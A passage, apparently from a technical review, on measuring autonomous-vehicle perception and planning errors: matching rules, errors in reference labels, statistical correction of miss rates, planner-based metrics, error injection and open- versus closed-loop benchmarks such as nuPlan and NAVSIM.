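| Road user | Software's output | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
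|---|---|---|---|
| Truck ahead, 12 m long | Box around the rear 5 m | Miss and false object (overlap 42%) | Match |
| Pedestrian at 15 m, in a box 0.8 m square | Box 0.4 m too far to the left | Miss and false object (overlap 33%) | Match |
| Cyclist hidden behind the truck | Nothing | Miss | Ignored |
| Pedestrian at 45 m | Nothing | Miss | Ignored |
| Total | | 4 misses, 2 false objects | No errors |

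The same output has a miss rate of 100% under one rule and zero under the other. Neither rule is right in every case. The lenient rule suits the truck better, because a car following it mainly needs the position of the truck's rear end. Hoss uses a similar truck to show that a third common rule, which requires the centres to be within 2 metres of each other, can fail too. Here the centres are 3.5 metres apart.

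It is debatable whether the cyclist can be ignored. The software could have remembered him from before he disappeared behind the truck, but a cautious planner might assume that somebody is there anyway. Ignoring the second pedestrian is harder to justify, since a car at 50 km/h would reach her in 3.2 seconds.

The rules of the tracking contest for nuScenes, a public collection of recordings, make such exclusions. They leave out objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on the type of object, and objects without at least one lidar or radar return. If a pedestrian in a dark coat produced no return, she would not be in the reference, and a detector that missed her would lose no points.

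The contest also requires the types to match. While Uber's software labelled the woman in Tempe a vehicle, she would count as a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle under that rule, even though the software had detected her in roughly the right place. If centres must be within 2 metres to match, the average position error cannot exceed 2 metres, because any larger error is counted as a miss and a false object.

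Testers also have to make choices about timing. The nuScenes contest compares the lists twice a second, so a miss that lasts 0.4 seconds can fall between two comparisons. A tester who compares every scan has to decide whether one skipped scan counts as a miss, and whether a pedestrian missed for three seconds counts once or 30 times. Hoss also recommends timing each list by when it reached the planner. If testers use the time of the scan instead, they treat a detection that took half a second to compute as if it had been available immediately.

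Hoss concludes that nobody can define misses completely objectively, because labelling always involves some judgement. He thinks miss counts can still support a safety argument if the tester states the rules clearly. Such details are easily left out, and he lists six choices that his own earlier study didn't publish. Even with clear rules, the tester can't tell from the count whether an error would have made the car drive dangerously.

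### Errors in the reference

Human labellers miss objects too. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, looked for missing labels in Lyft's public dataset and in a private one from their own research organisation. Leading commercial vendors had labelled both. The researchers found errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes they examined, including an unlabelled truck within 25 metres of the car.

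A tool called Fixy learns from existing labels what sizes and speeds are normal for each type of object. It then looks for objects that a detector reported consistently over time but no person labelled, and ranks them by how plausible they are. On Lyft's data, 69% of its top ten suggestions per scene were real labelling errors, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written rule.

To find out how many errors Fixy overlooked, the researchers checked every object in one 15-second scene from the private dataset. The labellers had missed 24 objects completely, and Fixy had found 18 of them. One scene is weak evidence of a general rate, but it shows how incomplete professional labels can be. In another case, both the labellers and an internal audit missed a motorcycle close to the car. Other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

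Labels can also mark things that aren't there. *AutoExpert* (2025) found many boxes in PandaSet, another public dataset, that matched no object in the camera images, so it relabelled part of the dataset.

These mistakes affect the count in different ways:

| What is really there | Software | Reference | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle | Reports it | Omits it | False object, wrongly |
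| A motorcycle | Omits it | Omits it | Nothing |
| An empty road | Omits nothing real | Contains a ghost | Miss, wrongly |
| An empty road | Reports a ghost | Contains the same ghost | Correct detection, wrongly |

Reviewers can find the first and third kinds of mistake by examining the disagreements. The second kind produces no disagreement, and Fixy can't find it either if the detector it relies on has missed the same object.

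The risk grows when the software and the reference rely on the same sensor data or similar training data, because common-cause errors can affect both, as they do in comparisons between sensors.

### Correcting a large count with a small sample

Suppose a company replays 1,000,000 one-second clips and compares the results with automatic labels. The comparison flags 20,000 clips in which the software seems to have missed a pedestrian. Reviewers check a random 500 of these and confirm 300, or 60%. About 12,000 of the flagged misses are therefore real, with a 95% interval of roughly 11,100 to 12,900.

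This corrects for ghosts in the reference but not for pedestrians whom both the software and the reference missed. To find those, the reviewers also have to sample clips that the comparison did not flag. Suppose they carefully label 5,000 clips drawn at random from the whole million:

- The comparison had flagged 100 of the 5,000, and the reviewers confirm 60 of those.
- They find a missed pedestrian in 20 clips that the comparison had not flagged.

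The sample contains 80 real misses, but the comparison reported 100, so it overstates the rate by 20 in 5,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The comparison flagged 2% of the million clips, so the corrected rate is 1.6%, or 16,000 clips. Of these, 4,000 were not flagged, so reviewing the flagged clips could not have found them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this kind of correction into a general method that also gives a valid confidence interval. They point out that survey statisticians had long used a similar estimate for averages. Let f be the automatic verdict on a clip (1 for a miss, 0 for none) and Y the human verdict. With n clips that people have checked and N that only the software has judged,

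corrected rate = average of f over the N clips − average of (f − Y) over the n clips

95% interval = corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Since N is very large, the second term under the root hardly matters, and the width of the interval depends mainly on how often the two verdicts differ. In the example they differ in 60 of 5,000 clips, and the interval is 16,000 ± 3,000. If the reviewers had used only their own 80 misses, the interval would have been 16,000 ± 3,500, so the million automatic labels narrowed it only slightly.

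Better automatic labels would improve the precision much more. If the reviewers had confirmed 95 of the 100 flagged clips and found only 5 further misses, the estimate would be 20,000 ± 1,300, compared with ± 3,900 from the human sample alone. Without the software, the reviewers would have had to label about nine times as many clips to get the same precision.

Poor automatic labels can make the corrected interval wider than the one from the human sample alone. For rare misses, this happens roughly when the wrong automatic verdicts outnumber the real misses. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the automatic verdicts a weight λ, which the software chooses from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 uses only the human sample.

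The correction still requires good human labels. It treats Y as the truth, so a motorcycle that the reviewers overlook stays out of the estimate. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), an annotator corrected automatic labels against camera images to produce a test set of 1,854 boxes. This saves time, but a person who starts from a nearly complete set of boxes may be less likely to notice a missing one. Reviewers should start from the raw recording for at least part of the sample.

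The basic method also assumes that the checked clips come from the same mix of driving as the rest, and the interval needs a reasonable number of errors in the sample. If the reviewers find none, they have to use the rule of three instead.

### Which drives reach the comparison

Public datasets are far too small to measure rare failures. Waymo's contains 1,150 recordings of 20 seconds, or 6.4 hours. Even if a detector missed nobody in all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses someone less than once every 2.1 hours on average.

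A fleet records far more than that, and the company can't label all of it in hindsight. At the speed of Waymo's 2021 labeller, labelling the logs of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take about 1,900 graphics processors running around the clock. If the company labels only drives with hard braking or a fault code, the comparison will miss failures on drives that had neither.

Random audits avoid this, and a company can combine them with triggers if it records the odds of selection. Suppose it keeps every triggered clip and a random 1 in 1,000 of the others, then finds 300 misses in the triggered clips and 40 in the random ones. Each of the 40 represents about 1,000 misses, so the estimated total is 40,300, give or take 30%. With the triggered clips alone, the company would have found fewer than 1% of them.

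Shadow mode extends the search to customers' cars. A car runs new software in the background while a person or the existing software drives, and the new software's commands never reach the steering or brakes. When the new software's output differs from the driver's actions or the existing software's output, the car can save and upload a clip. The new software runs live on the car's own computer, which avoids some of the timing problems of a rerun if the computer has enough capacity for both programs.

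Disagreements between two versions show which is better but not how good either is. Suppose the old software misses 1,200 pedestrians and the new software misses 1,000, including 700 that the old software also misses. The cars upload the 500 cases that only the old software missed and the 300 that only the new software missed. Reviewers can work out from these that the new version misses 200 fewer pedestrians, but they never see the 700 that both missed. This overlap could well be large, since Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data made many of the same mistakes.

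A driver's reactions are a more independent check. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian who is not on the new software's list, the car can save the clip. But drivers also brake for many other reasons, and these clips have much the same gaps as test drivers' takeovers. The company can fill some of those gaps by having the cars also upload random clips and labeling them in hindsight.

For planning software, shadow mode has the same limitation as open-loop replay, because the car never carries out the new planner's commands.

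## From 2020: which perception errors lead to unsafe driving

Hindsight labels can show how many road users a detector missed, but the standard scores weight all misses about equally, whether the detector missed a parked car behind a wall or a pedestrian ten metres ahead. A detector could therefore score better by finding more parked cars while becoming more likely to cause a crash. From 2020, researchers tried to weight perception errors by their effect on the car's driving.

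### Comparing two plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, ran the same planner on the true list of objects and on the detector's list. If the planner produced the same plan from both lists, the detector's errors did not affect the driving.

Their planner is a neural network that predicts where the car will be at intervals of a quarter of a second, up to about four seconds ahead. It divides the surroundings into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives each square a probability. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. To compare two plans, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

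D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all squares of P × ln(P/Q)

P is the distribution the planner produces from the true list, and Q is the one it produces from the detector's list. The score, called the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is the sum of D over all the future moments. A perfect detector scores zero, and a higher score is worse.

The following invented example reduces the plan to two outcomes, stopping and driving on.

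| Detector's error | Chance of stopping, true list | Chance of stopping, detector's list | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a parked car behind a wall | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Misses a pedestrian ahead | 90% | 2% | 3.2 |
| Reports a ghost ahead | 2% | 90% | 2.2 |

The score ignores the parked car, as intended. But it measures how much the plan changed, whether or not the change is dangerous, so a needless stop scores over two-thirds as much as driving into a pedestrian. In the researchers' test of a leading detector, the worst moment came when a false object made the truck ahead seem to be reversing, and the planner expected the car to stop.

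When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if the vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties, hardly changed.

Online workers also compared two sets of errors in the same scene and picked the more dangerous one. In 79% of 730 responses, they agreed with PKL over the nuScenes score. This is decent evidence that PKL matches intuition better, but it comes from only 75 scenes, all chosen because the two scores disagreed. Some workers also seem to have misunderstood the task, since their comments described collisions when the animations only showed detection errors. Nobody checked whether the errors workers picked would have caused more crashes.

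The score also reflects the planner's weaknesses. If a planner has learned to give pedestrians little weight, a missed pedestrian barely changes the detector's score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based metric, therefore advises engineers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner.

### Nearly perfect scores before a crash

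How good can perception look while the car still crashes? Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the highest-scoring errors that would cause a collision in a simulator. Their search works as follows:

1. Run a scenario with perfect perception and record how the other vehicles move.
2. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If the car now crashes, that vehicle matters.
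3. Shorten the hidden stretch as far as possible while the car still crashes.
4. Try small random changes, such as restoring some of the hidden detections slightly out of place. Keep a change if it raises the perception score and the car still crashes.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search ended with an error sequence that had 389 correct detections and one miss. The reported positions were off by 6 centimetres on average and the headings by about 2 degrees. The sequence had a nuScenes score of 0.98 out of 1, but the car crashed. Most of the error sequences the search found scored higher than 99% of the results that BEVFusion, a strong camera-and-lidar detector, achieved on real recordings.

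When the car was following another vehicle in its lane, the search found crashes only with much worse perception. In those crashes, the planner missed at least 63 detections, and the scores were between 0.78 and 0.88.

Sequences like the one in the left turn may be very rare on the road. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random samples of BEVFusion-like errors caused no crash in any scenario. By the rule of three, the crash rate from ordinary errors is below about 3% per scenario, which is a loose bound. They also found that small random changes to a crash-causing sequence usually prevented the crash while the score stayed high. This suggests that only a narrow range of errors around each sequence causes a crash, but there could be a great many such sequences. The researchers say that they can't calculate the total probability, so they can't show that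 it is above or below any safety limit.

### Deciding whether a detected failure matters

If a car brakes for every perception failure its runtime monitor detects, it will brake constantly, mostly for failures that don't affect its path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) adds a second stage that estimates whether a detected failure endangers the current plan.

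Suppose the monitor reports that the camera has missed a vehicle that the radar detected. The software builds an alternative scene that includes the vehicle, then predicts 1,000 possible futures for the scene as perceived and 1,000 for the alternative. It gives each future a danger score, based for example on how close the vehicles are and how fast they are closing. With A as the danger score in the perceived scene and B as the score in the alternative, the risk is

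risk = P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

In the best-performing version, θ is the level that 99% of the futures in the perceived scene stay below. The risk is therefore the probability that the corrected scene is unusually dangerous when the perceived one looks normal. A and B are related, because most of the scene is the same, but the software samples them separately, which doesn't show how they vary together. So it calculates a lower bound on the risk that holds for any relationship between them, and raises an alarm if the bound is above 90%.

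The researchers designed 100 scenarios with failures such as a flickering pedestrian or a misread traffic light. The car crashed in 24 of them. The method flagged 22 of the 24 and raised 5 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.86. On average, the first alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision. The best existing method they tested scored 0.43, which is a weak baseline because an alarm that sounded in all 100 scenarios would have scored 0.39.

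The test included only 24 crashes, so the 95% interval for the share caught is wide, from about 73% to 99%. The base-rate problem applies here too. At the test's error rates, if one perception failure in 1,000 ended in a crash, only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

The method's main limitation for silent failures is that it starts from a failure that a monitor has already detected, so it can't help if every sensor misses the same pedestrian. Antonante and colleagues assumed that a monitor had detected the failure, and they created the alternative scenes by adding small errors to the ground truth.

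### Adding errors without simulating the sensors

Engineers can run the whole car in simulation to find out how a detector's ordinary errors affect driving. But generating realistic camera images and laser returns takes a lot of computing, and they may still differ from real ones. A perception error model avoids generating this sensor data. It takes the simulator's true object list and alters it as the real perception software might, for example by removing a cyclist or moving a car half a metre. The planner then receives the altered list.

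In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labels to learn what errors it makes. They then added those errors to simulated drives to compare a camera, a lidar and a combination of the two in three urban scenarios. Sadeghi and colleagues used a similar model to generate the BEVFusion-like errors for tuning their system. It is a small neural network that predicts whether the detector will find an object and how far off the detected position will be.

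These models are fast because they produce a list of objects instead of millions of pixels. They can also provide the natural error probabilities required for importance sampling.

An error model that treats each moment as independent, as Warner and colleagues' did, can match the real detector's miss rate and still mispredict how the car will drive. If a detector runs ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in a random 10% of frames, it will almost never miss her for a whole second. Real misses can easily last that long, for example while a reflection hides her. Many trackers keep an object on their list for a short time after the detector loses it (up to a second in Sadeghi and colleagues' system). Such a tracker would keep the pedestrian on its list through nearly all the simulated misses but drop her during long real ones.

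The model also leaves out any miss that the human labellers shared with the detector.

### From misses per hour to crashes per hour

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, proposed a simple calculation that needs no simulation. The title refers to the mean time between failures, which here means collisions. A missed vehicle causes a crash only if it coincides with a dangerous traffic situation, so

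crash rate = rate of severe misses × probability of a dangerous situation

A miss is "severe" if it could lead to a collision with serious or fatal injuries. To find the second factor, the researchers used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or was less than five seconds from a collision with the car behind it. By their figures, a car spends 30.8% of its time in such situations at 80 to 100 km/h, 17.6% at 100 to 130 km/h and 11.5% above 130 km/h. The average, weighted by how often people drive at each speed, is 19.9%.

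To have no more than one serious collision in 10,000 hours, the car could therefore have at most

(1/10,000) / 0.199 ≈ 0.0005 severe misses per hour,

or one every 2,000 hours. Even that target is 13 times worse than human drivers on German motorways, who have one serious accident every 130,000 hours.

The researchers then tested a lidar-based detector on 5,040 seconds of Lyft's recordings and found severe misses in 17 frames, or about 12 per hour. The paper mistakenly gives this as 12.1 "errors/second", but its later calculation uses the hourly rate. The required rate is about 24,000 times lower. At 12 misses per hour, the formula predicts a serious collision every 25 minutes.

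No robotaxi performs that badly, and Oboril and colleagues don't suggest that one does. They chose an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects only to demonstrate the method, whereas a commercial car would combine several sensors. The example is still useful for examining the assumptions, because changing some of them changes the answer several-fold.

The 17 frames came from only three events. Counting events rather than frames gives 2.1 misses per hour instead of 12, and a collision every 2.3 hours. The frame count also depends on the recording rate. At ten frames a second instead of five, the same three events would have counted as about 34 misses. The researchers acknowledge that they treat each frame as a new situation and plan to include duration later. Even the event rate is uncertain, since three events are consistent with a rate from about 0.4 to 6 per hour.

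The predicted crash rate is too high, partly because the formula assumes that every severe miss in a dangerous situation causes a crash. A car five seconds from a collision can fail to detect the vehicle ahead for a fifth of a second and still have plenty of time to brake. The recordings also lacked detailed speeds, so the researchers treated every missed vehicle as stationary and the car as travelling at the speed limit, which raises the predicted rate further.

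Multiplying the two factors also assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent. If heavy spray hides vehicles and makes drivers brake, misses and dangerous situations coincide more often than they would by chance, and the true crash rate is higher. The two factors also come from different data. The misses are from Lyft's recordings, because no public dataset covering motorways was large enough, and the traffic situations are from German motorways with human drivers. An automated car that kept more distance would spend less time in danger.

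### Eighteen thousand crossings

Researchers can also insert errors deliberately and count the crashes. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a one-way street on which five vehicles had the right of way. The controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to pass through it. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without added errors and 9,661 with the module that injects errors switched on.

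A little over 1% of the crossings without added errors ended in a collision. The table compares the odds of a collision (crashes divided by runs without a crash) with that baseline.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle missing from the list | 5.2 |
| A blind region to the left | 4.9 |
| Positions rotated, as if by a misaligned camera | 2.5 |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
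| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 (could be chance) |

The effects varied widely around these averages. The traffic came from the left, and rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. The odds rose sixfold when the missing or invented vehicle was first in the line, but fell to about a quarter of the baseline when it was third, perhaps because the error happened to send the car towards a safer gap.

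The researchers also varied the probability of an error and how long it lasted. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% had no significant effect on collisions. At 10%, the odds of a collision were 2.4 times the baseline, and at 50% they were 8.5 times. Errors classed as permanent multiplied the odds by 3.9, and intermittent ones by 2.3.

The results at an error probability of 1% do not show that rare errors are harmless. For a permanent error, the software decided at random, once at the start of each run, whether the error would occur at all. At 1%, only about ten of nearly 1,000 such runs contained one. For an intermittent error, the software decided again in every control cycle of 14.5 milliseconds. At 1%, a vehicle would vanish for one cycle roughly every second and a half, and even at top speed it moves only 22 centimetres in one cycle. The 1% result therefore combines many runs without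 any error and many with a barely noticeable flicker. It provides little evidence of what happens when a car stops detecting a vehicle for three seconds once in 100 crossings. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

Another result raises doubt about the baseline. On average, the car passed 8.62 metres from the nearest vehicle without added errors, and 1.62 metres closer when errors had a probability of 1%. At 50%, the reduction was almost the same, 1.77 metres. Nearly half of the runs at 1% contained no error, so the errors seem unlikely to have caused most of the reduction. Something else may have differed between the baseline runs and the runs with injected errors, so comparing the latter with each other is probably more reliable than comparing them with the baseline.

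### Why planning failures dominate in one model

Oboril and colleagues left planning failures out of their calculation because they reasoned that a formal set of safety rules could prevent them. Two of these researchers later co-wrote *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), which includes planning and reaches a very different view of its importance.

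In this model, a drive is a random sequence of states. The car is at an intersection or between intersections, driving fast or slowly, and either has to brake for a hazard or doesn't. When a hazard begins, perception detects it in time or overlooks it for a while. The planner may then fail to respond properly. The researchers estimated from recorded traffic how often a car moves between states and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving.

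| Failures included | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000; planner perfect if it detects the hazard in time | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Planner fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵; perception perfect | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

When both perception and the planner could fail, the result depended almost entirely on how often the planner failed after a timely detection. Varying the probability of overlooking a hazard between one in a million and one in 10,000 made hardly any difference.

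However, 1 in 1,000 is a probability per hazard and 10⁻⁵ is a rate over time, so the two inputs are hard to compare, as the researchers note. The result also depends on what the model assumes about overlooked hazards. In the runs that combined both kinds of failure, an accident could not happen until perception had detected the hazard. After that, the highest accident rate they tried was 10⁻³, which is presumably per hour like the model's other rates. An earlier version, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, estimated from motorway recordings that a hazard lasts 4.2 seconds on average. An accident rate of 10⁻³ per hour over 4.2 seconds gives

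0.001 × 4.2 / 3,600 ≈ 1 in a million

An overlooked hazard is therefore almost harmless in these runs, which is largely why planning failures dominate. Oboril and colleagues assumed the opposite, that every severe miss in a dangerous situation ends in a crash. The true probability of a crash after such a miss must lie between one in a million and certainty, but neither model measures it.

Popov and colleagues did not have data for several of these values, so they varied them to see which ones mattered. This is sensible at the design stage, but the model's ranking of perception and planning is not a finding about real cars.

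### The same errors with a different planner

The experiments all show that an error's effect depends on its position relative to the car's path. In Philion and colleagues' test, missing a nearby vehicle changed the plan more than missing a distant one, and in the crossing simulations the first two vehicles mattered far more than the third. The experiments also suggest that long misses are usually worse than short ones. The left turn with a single miss is an exception, but in that case a search program had chosen when the miss occurred and added matching position errors.

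How much harm an error does depends on the planner. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, one planner may cope well with ghost objects and badly with wrong labels, while another does the reverse. The crossing simulations used a simple controller that picks gaps in the traffic. A planner that also braked hard for vehicles it detected late might have avoided some of the collisions. Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in different scenarios. The one making a left turn crashed after far smaller errors than the one following a lane, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the planners rather than the scenarios.

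The harm a label error does depends on how the rest of the software handles it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded an object's history each time the object's label changed. The version Uber wrote after the crash no longer does this, so label changes should do much less harm. An engineer who weighted label errors by their effect on the earlier version would give them too much weight for the newer one.

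## From 2021: whether replay and simulation show what would have happened

Hindsight labels can often show whether a pedestrian was in the street, but no recording shows what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. To test a planner, engineers therefore have to assume how other people would have reacted and what the sensors would have recorded.

### Collisions that replay invents and failures it hides

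The simplest assumption is that other road users would have done what they did in the recording, so the software under test moves the simulated car while the surrounding traffic follows the log. This can produce false collisions, so Waymo added a model of human reactions to its replays of takeovers.

Suppose a car was travelling at 50 km/h with another car 20 metres behind it. In the replay, new software brakes for a pedestrian four seconds earlier than the recorded car did, at 4 metres per second squared. The car behind keeps to its recorded 50 km/h and hits the simulated car 3.2 seconds later, at a relative speed of about 45 km/h. A real driver who reacted within a second and braked equally hard would have stopped 6 metres short, so the replay shows a crash even though the new software is better.

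In *SimNet* (2021), Bergamini, Ye and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving division measured how much it matters whether other road users respond to the car. They trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of recorded traffic to control those road users one step at a time, so that they could react to the car. They then tested one planner, a network trained to imitate human driving, in both replayed and simulated traffic.

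| Problem reported | Traffic follows the log | Traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Collision from behind | 60 | 2 |
| Collision from the side | 4 | 9 |
| Car fails to move when it should | 32 | 124 |

Many of the 60 collisions from behind were false, as in the example above. In others, the planner was at fault because it kept its car stopped at a green light until the recorded car behind drove into it. Reclassifying all 60 wouldn't explain the 92 extra cases in which the car failed to move.

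When the researchers looked at these, they found that the planner had learned to copy the cars around it and would not set off at a junction unless those cars moved first. In the log the other cars always set off on time, so the planner did too, and the fault did not show up in replay. The simulated drivers had the same weakness because they had also learned by imitation, so the simulator may have partly caused some of the 124 cases.

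A car that won't start is mostly a nuisance, but the same mechanism could hide a more dangerous failure. A planner that has learned to brake whenever the car in the next lane brakes would pass every replay in which that car stopped for a pedestrian, even if the planner did not respond to pedestrians at all.

### Several right answers

The usual open-loop test avoids simulation by comparing the planner's intended path with the path the human driver took. It treats the human's path as ground truth, although a planner often has several acceptable choices.

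For example, a delivery van blocks part of the lane, and the human driver pulls out and passes it at a steady 36 km/h. One planner brakes gently and waits behind the van. Over four seconds, its path is 6.7 metres from the human's on average. Another planner copies the human but passes 40 centimetres closer to the van and scrapes it. Its path is at most 0.4 metres from the human's on average, so the planner that crashes scores much better.

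The test can also be too easy. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced an alternative, notes that about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes are simple straight driving. A network given only the car's own motion, and no sensor data, matched the best published path errors on that dataset.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) showed that a network's error on recorded drives can be a poor guide to how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then let it steer and counted the trips it completed. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between error and success was only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed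 most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The one that crashed had made a brief, large mistake in a turn, which hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

Adding images recorded by cameras pointed 30 degrees to each side raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car would record after drifting off course, so they test whether a network can recover from its own small errors.

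### The nuPlan scores

*NuPlan* (2021) introduced the first public benchmark that tested planners in closed loop on real recorded traffic. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran a range of planners on 1,118 of its scenarios and scored most of the planners in both open loop and closed loop. All scores run from 0 to 100.

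| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic follows the log | Closed loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a network that ignores other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 plans and picks one | 42 | 93 | 92 |
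| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planner with the best open-loop score used only the centre line of its lane and its own recent motion as input. In closed loop, its small errors accumulated until it sometimes left the road. The planner that used a fixed rule more than twenty years old had the worst open-loop score but outperformed every purely learned planner in closed loop.

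PDM-Hybrid shows how little the open-loop score can have to do with driving. It is PDM-Closed with a network that adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller never uses that part. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, and the driving scores stayed the same. (The 93 may be somewhat flattering, because PDM-Closed picks its plans with a formula much like the benchmark's own.)

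The last row is a reason to be careful with the closed-loop scores too. The same human drive scores 14 points lower when simulated drivers replace the recorded ones, probably because the simulated traffic arrives at different times from the real traffic and gets in the way. nuPlan also gives every planner the true list of objects, so none of these scores reflects a missed pedestrian.

### Four seconds at a time

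*NAVSIM* is a compromise between the two kinds of test. The planner receives real camera and lidar data and plans once. A simulated car then follows that plan for four seconds while other road users move as they did in the recording. Because the planner never plans again, the test doesn't need images from new positions, and because the simulation is short, it matters less that other road users don't react to the car. A plan that hits another road user or leaves the road normally scores zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, time to collision and comfort, so a safe plan can score well even if it differs from what the human driver did.

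The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. Before this filtering, a car that kept its speed and direction constant scored 79 out of 100, and the human driver scored 91. After filtering, the car scored 22 and the human driver scored 95.

A car loses no points for being hit from behind. This rule removes false crashes like the one in the first example, but it also means that a car loses no points if it is hit from behind after braking hard for an object that isn't there. *NAVSIM* states that a good score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, and recommends testing in a full simulator as well.

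Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage. Before the test, software generates images of what the car might see four seconds later from various positions. The planner plans again from each position, and positions closer to where its first plan ended count more towards the score. Across 83 planners, the correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score rose from 0.83 with one stage to 0.89 with two. But all 83 worked from the true object list instead of camera images, so the result is no evidence that the generated images are good enough to test perception.

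In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90 across eight systems. Between path error and the Bench2Drive score, it was −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would be perfect. A correlation that weak could easily be due to chance with so few systems.

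The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. However, all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision part, and the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but fell from third place to fifth because it drove too cautiously. The low correlation therefore matters less to somebody who wants to know how often a planner does something dangerous.

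These comparisons are between benchmarks. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is still unclear whether offline tests reflect performance on the road.

### Road users that react

The Intelligent Driver Model, the fixed rule in the nuPlan table, also controls the reacting traffic in that benchmark. It computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

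acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s\* the desired gap, and δ a constant that sets how sharply acceleration falls as the vehicle nears v₀. A slow vehicle with exactly the desired gap hardly accelerates. If the gap halves, the last term becomes 4 and the vehicle brakes at about 3a.

Such drivers are never distracted by their phones, and they never leave their lane to avoid a crash. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, warns that testing against them may also favour a planner that uses the same rule. Dauner and colleagues' scores show little sign of this, since the rule scored 77 in traffic that followed it too and 76 in recorded traffic. In Cao and colleagues' test, only the vehicles reacted, and pedestrians walked their recorded paths whatever the car did.

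Learned road users are more varied, but it is hard to say what makes them realistic. Bergamini and colleagues found that when the car repeated its recorded drive, their simulated road users were on average 3 metres from the real ones after five seconds. Replaying the log would give a perfect score of zero. They also placed a stationary car in front of a moving one, and the simulated driver stopped in time in 97% of cases, while a car replayed from the log never did.

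*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how other road users react to the car. It uses 2,636 nuPlan scenarios in which the car follows a different path from the recorded one, chosen so that others would need to react and could reasonably do so. When the other traffic was replayed as recorded, 83% of the scenarios ended in a collision with the car. The table shows how many vehicles per 100 scenarios hit the car and were at fault.

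| Control of the other vehicles | Car follows its own new path | Model also controls the car |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 98 | – |
| CTG | 62 | 25 |
| VBD | 23 | 8 |
| MTR | 15 | 8 |
| SMART | 14 | 1.3 |
| TrajTok | 14 | 1.0 |

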